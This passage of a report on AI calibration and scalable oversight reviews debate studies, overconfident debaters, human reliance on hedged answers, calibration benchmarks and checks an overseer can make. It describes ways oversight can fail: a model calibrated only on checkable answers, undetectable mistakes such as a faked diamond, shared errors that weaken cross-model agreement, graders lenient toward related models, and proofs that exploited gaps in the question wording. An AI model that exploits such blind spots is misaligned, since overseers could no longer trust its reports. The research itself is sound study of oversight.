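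The changes for people in consultancy and for Claude Sonnet 4 in debate could be due to chance. Debate helped people, but a judge who is right 57.6% of the time on two-option questions is still a very weak supervisor. Some of the gain may also reflect people's low starting accuracy, which was below the 50% expected from guessing.

The human judges' confidence was informative but too high. Carro and colleagues pooled the judgments people made after reading debates and found that 61.3% were right. Among judgments made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75.0% were right. If the scores are read as probabilities, these judgments were overconfident by at least 10 points. This is a loose reading because the scale ran from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident". Still, a developer who used these scores as soft labels would probably train the student on targets that were too high.

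Debating models can be overconfident too. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 policy debates between pairs drawn from ten models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. After each of three speeches, each model privately stated its chance of winning. The average rose from 72.9% to 83.3%, and in 61.7% of the debates both sides ended above 75%. Only one side can win, so a calibrated average would be 50%, 33 points below the final average.

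When models debated copies of themselves, their average confidence still rose from 64.1% to 75.2%, so differences in ability between opponents don't explain the increase. Even when they were told that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, it rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. The models are old by now, and their chance of winning a debate is not the same as their chance of being right. But a judge who relied on the debaters' confidence would often have heard both sides predict that they would win.

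A larger difference in ability between overseer and model seems to make oversight harder. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study of four oversight games. At a fixed difference in ability, debate had the highest success rate of the four, but the success rate of every game fell as the overseen system became stronger.

### How people act on a model's confidence

Even a calibrated model can mislead people if they misread its wording. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people questions about little-known capital cities, each with the opening words of an AI assistant's answer, and let them either rely on the answer or choose to look it up. People relied on emphatic openings such as "I'm certain it's" about 90% of the time, and on plain ones such as "The answer is" about as often. They chose to look up about 90% of the hedged answers. A model that doesn't mention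 its doubts therefore sounds nearly as sure as one that claims certainty.

Zhou and colleagues then gave three more groups of 25 people 50 questions each, with feedback after every decision. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking up the answer scored zero. With a calibrated assistant, people made the right decision 97% of the time. A second assistant gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds and was calibrated for the remaining 30. People relied on those wrong answers 73% of the time. Their decisions were right 76% of the time in the early rounds and 86% in the later ones, so they had only partly recovered.

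They also started relying on hedged answers more often, 9% of the time compared with 3% in the control setting, even though every hedged answer from this assistant was wrong. Early underconfidence did less lasting damage. People who saw five correct but hedged answers scored 66% in the early rounds and 98% afterwards.

The groups were small, the answers were scripted, and real users may know more about the subject. But the participants learned after every round whether they had decided well, and this feedback still didn't fully correct their judgment. An overseer of work that nobody can check doesn't get such feedback.

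### Are current frontier models calibrated?

Two of the main system cards from September 2026 report more on factual errors than on calibration. Anthropic tests factual knowledge without web access using AA-Omniscience, where a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer -1 and a declined answer 0. Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 0.57, slightly below its predecessor's, and declined fewer questions.

If a model has a chance p of being right, its expected score from answering is 2p − 1, so it should answer whenever p is above 0.5. The score therefore tests whether the model answers when its chance of being right is above 50% and declines when it is below. It doesn't show whether answers given with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time. A score of 0.57 could come from a model that is right on 57% of questions and declines the rest, or from one that answers every question and is wrong on 21.5%.

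OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests factual accuracy on conversations in which users had reported errors by earlier models. GPT-6 Astra made fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the reported ones. The section on factual errors doesn't include a calibration measure, although OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report included one.

Independent tests provide some evidence. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) measured the stated confidence of 19 language models on 15 tasks. The median expected calibration error was 0.066 for Claude Opus 5, 0.073 for Fable 5.1 and 0.075 for Sonnet 5. The other 16 models all had medians above 0.157. On the private multiple-choice questions of *ConfidenceBench* (2026), two models had a better Brier score than the human tester. More reasoning and larger model size generally helped, but newer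 models were not always better calibrated.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six models questions about charts and tables.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | Overconfidence gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.1% | 97.9% | +0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.1% | 89.3% | −7.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 96.1% | 89.9% | −6.2 |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 95.1% | 93.6% | −1.5 |
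| Grok-4.6 | 94.1% | 88.7% | −5.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 97.8% | +13.5 |

Most of these models were close to calibrated or underconfident, but the questions were easy for them. Sánchez also had models search a folder of financial documents. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy was 82.9% when the folder contained only relevant documents and 78.9% when it also contained irrelevant ones. On the seven questions that needed about five linked look-ups, the six models were right only 38% to 71% of the time with the full folder. Sánchez warns that a model states the same confidence whether it is right or wrong. The accuracy figures come from a lenient automatic grader, and a later audit found that several of the study's conclusions depended on that grader.

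### When the questions get harder

Good calibration on familiar questions may not hold on harder ones. Wang and colleagues trained a model to state its confidence accurately, but its calibration still did not hold on harder mathematics.

Claude Opus 4.6, an untreated model, was well calibrated on the chemistry questions used by Zhang and colleagues, and *ConfidenceBench* found it underconfident on all four question types in the benchmark. But on the very hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it was right 34.4% of the time with a calibration error of 46%, according to the February 2026 results in the wiki article *Humanity's Last Exam*. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 45.9% of the time with a calibration error of 50%.

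Scale AI, which publishes those results, calculates calibration error from stated confidence, using a variant of ECE that squares the differences before averaging and so gives large ones more weight. An investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse also suggested that about 30% of the exam's labels for text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. A model that confidently gives the right answer to a mislabelled question looks overconfident, like the perfect student scored against a weak supervisor. However, wrong labels in two subjects probably explain only part of such large calibration errors.

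The hardest test so far used unsolved problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. The model stated its chance for each one, then tried to prove or disprove it. The researchers excluded 13 conjectures that were already solved or badly stated, which left 87 to score.

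| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Mean stated chance | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model solved nine, but its forecasts implied about 54. Its stated chance of success averaged 61.7%, while its success rate was 10.3%, an overconfidence gap of 51 points. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than if it had stated 50% every time. According to Khaitan and colleagues, the common cause was that the model mistook a plausible first step for a full proof.

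The ranking was still useful, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures it gave at least 75% confidence, compared with 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with limited time would have done well to start with the highest-scoring conjectures, even though those scores overstated the chance of success.

The gap may be smaller for conjectures that the model didn't choose, because picking the conjectures with the highest estimates tends to select overestimates. Some of the conjectures were also related, so the results aren't fully independent, and the amount of effort for each wasn't fixed. But a gap of 51 points is too large for these limitations to explain easily.

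### Checks an overseer can make

The most direct way to check a model's stated confidence is to find the true answers to a random sample of questions, but verifying high confidence takes a large sample. If a model is wrong 1% of the time, the chance of finding no mistakes in n random answers is 0.99^n, which falls below 5% only when n reaches 299. An overseer therefore needs about 300 checked answers with no mistakes to have good evidence that answers stated at 99% confidence are wrong no more than 1% of the time.

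The sample also has to represent the answers the overseer will rely on. Suppose people can check half of a model's answers, and the model states 95% confidence in all of them but is right on 95% of those people can check and 65% of those they can't. The model would look perfectly calibrated however many of the checkable answers people tested, but it is overconfident by 15 points overall and by 30 on the answers people can't check, where its confidence matters most.

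Some answers can be checked later. A forecast eventually comes true or not, and a proposed proof can be checked with Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. Khaitan and colleagues recorded the stated chances on August 12, 2026 and counted results through September 1. Verification still needed human judgment. The model produced answers to 11 conjectures that were open at the start, but two of the answers exploited conditions missing from the questions. Those two were correct for the questions as written but didn't solve the problems the mathematicians had meant to pose.

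Some decisions also can't wait for outcomes, and some mistakes never become visible. If a plan replaces a diamond with a good fake, the camera footage will seem to confirm the prediction that the diamond is safe.

Contradictions can expose miscalibration without any true labels. An overseer can ask for the probability of a statement and, separately, of its opposite, then check whether the two probabilities add up to 100%. Prasad and Nguyen's debaters failed a similar test by a wide margin. But a model can pass and still be miscalibrated. A human simulator would pass whenever the people it imitates are consistent, and so would a student that copies its supervisor's mistakes with full confidence.

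An overseer can also ask several models and trust the answers on which they agree. How much this helps depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. Suppose two models are each right on 90% of two-option questions.

| Questions both get wrong | Questions on which they agree | Accuracy when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 82% | 98.8% |
| 5% | 90% | 94.4% |
| 10% (identical errors) | 100% | 90.0% |

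As the models share more mistakes, they agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. An overseer who treats frequent agreement as a good sign would be most reassured in the bottom row, where the second model adds no information. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, which is a problem for this method.

Discussion between similar models can make their judgments less accurate. Carro and colleagues formed panels of three or seven AI judges, instructed some to start with a true belief about the topic and others with a false one, and let them discuss each debate. In three-judge panels of only Claude Sonnet 4, a judge in the minority gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 18.7% and 25.8%. Discussion raised the accuracy of the mixed seven-judge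 panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, while panels of a single model became slightly less accurate. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the choice of models may not explain the whole difference.

Models can also be biased towards the output of related models when they grade it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 scored transcripts of bad behaviour more leniently when it was told that Claude had written them, though only by 0.1 points out of 10. A bias that small would rarely change a decision, and shared mistakes are probably the bigger risk. An overseer can estimate how many mistakes two models share by testing both on questions with known answers, but that estimate will be too low if the models make the same mistakes more often on harder questions.
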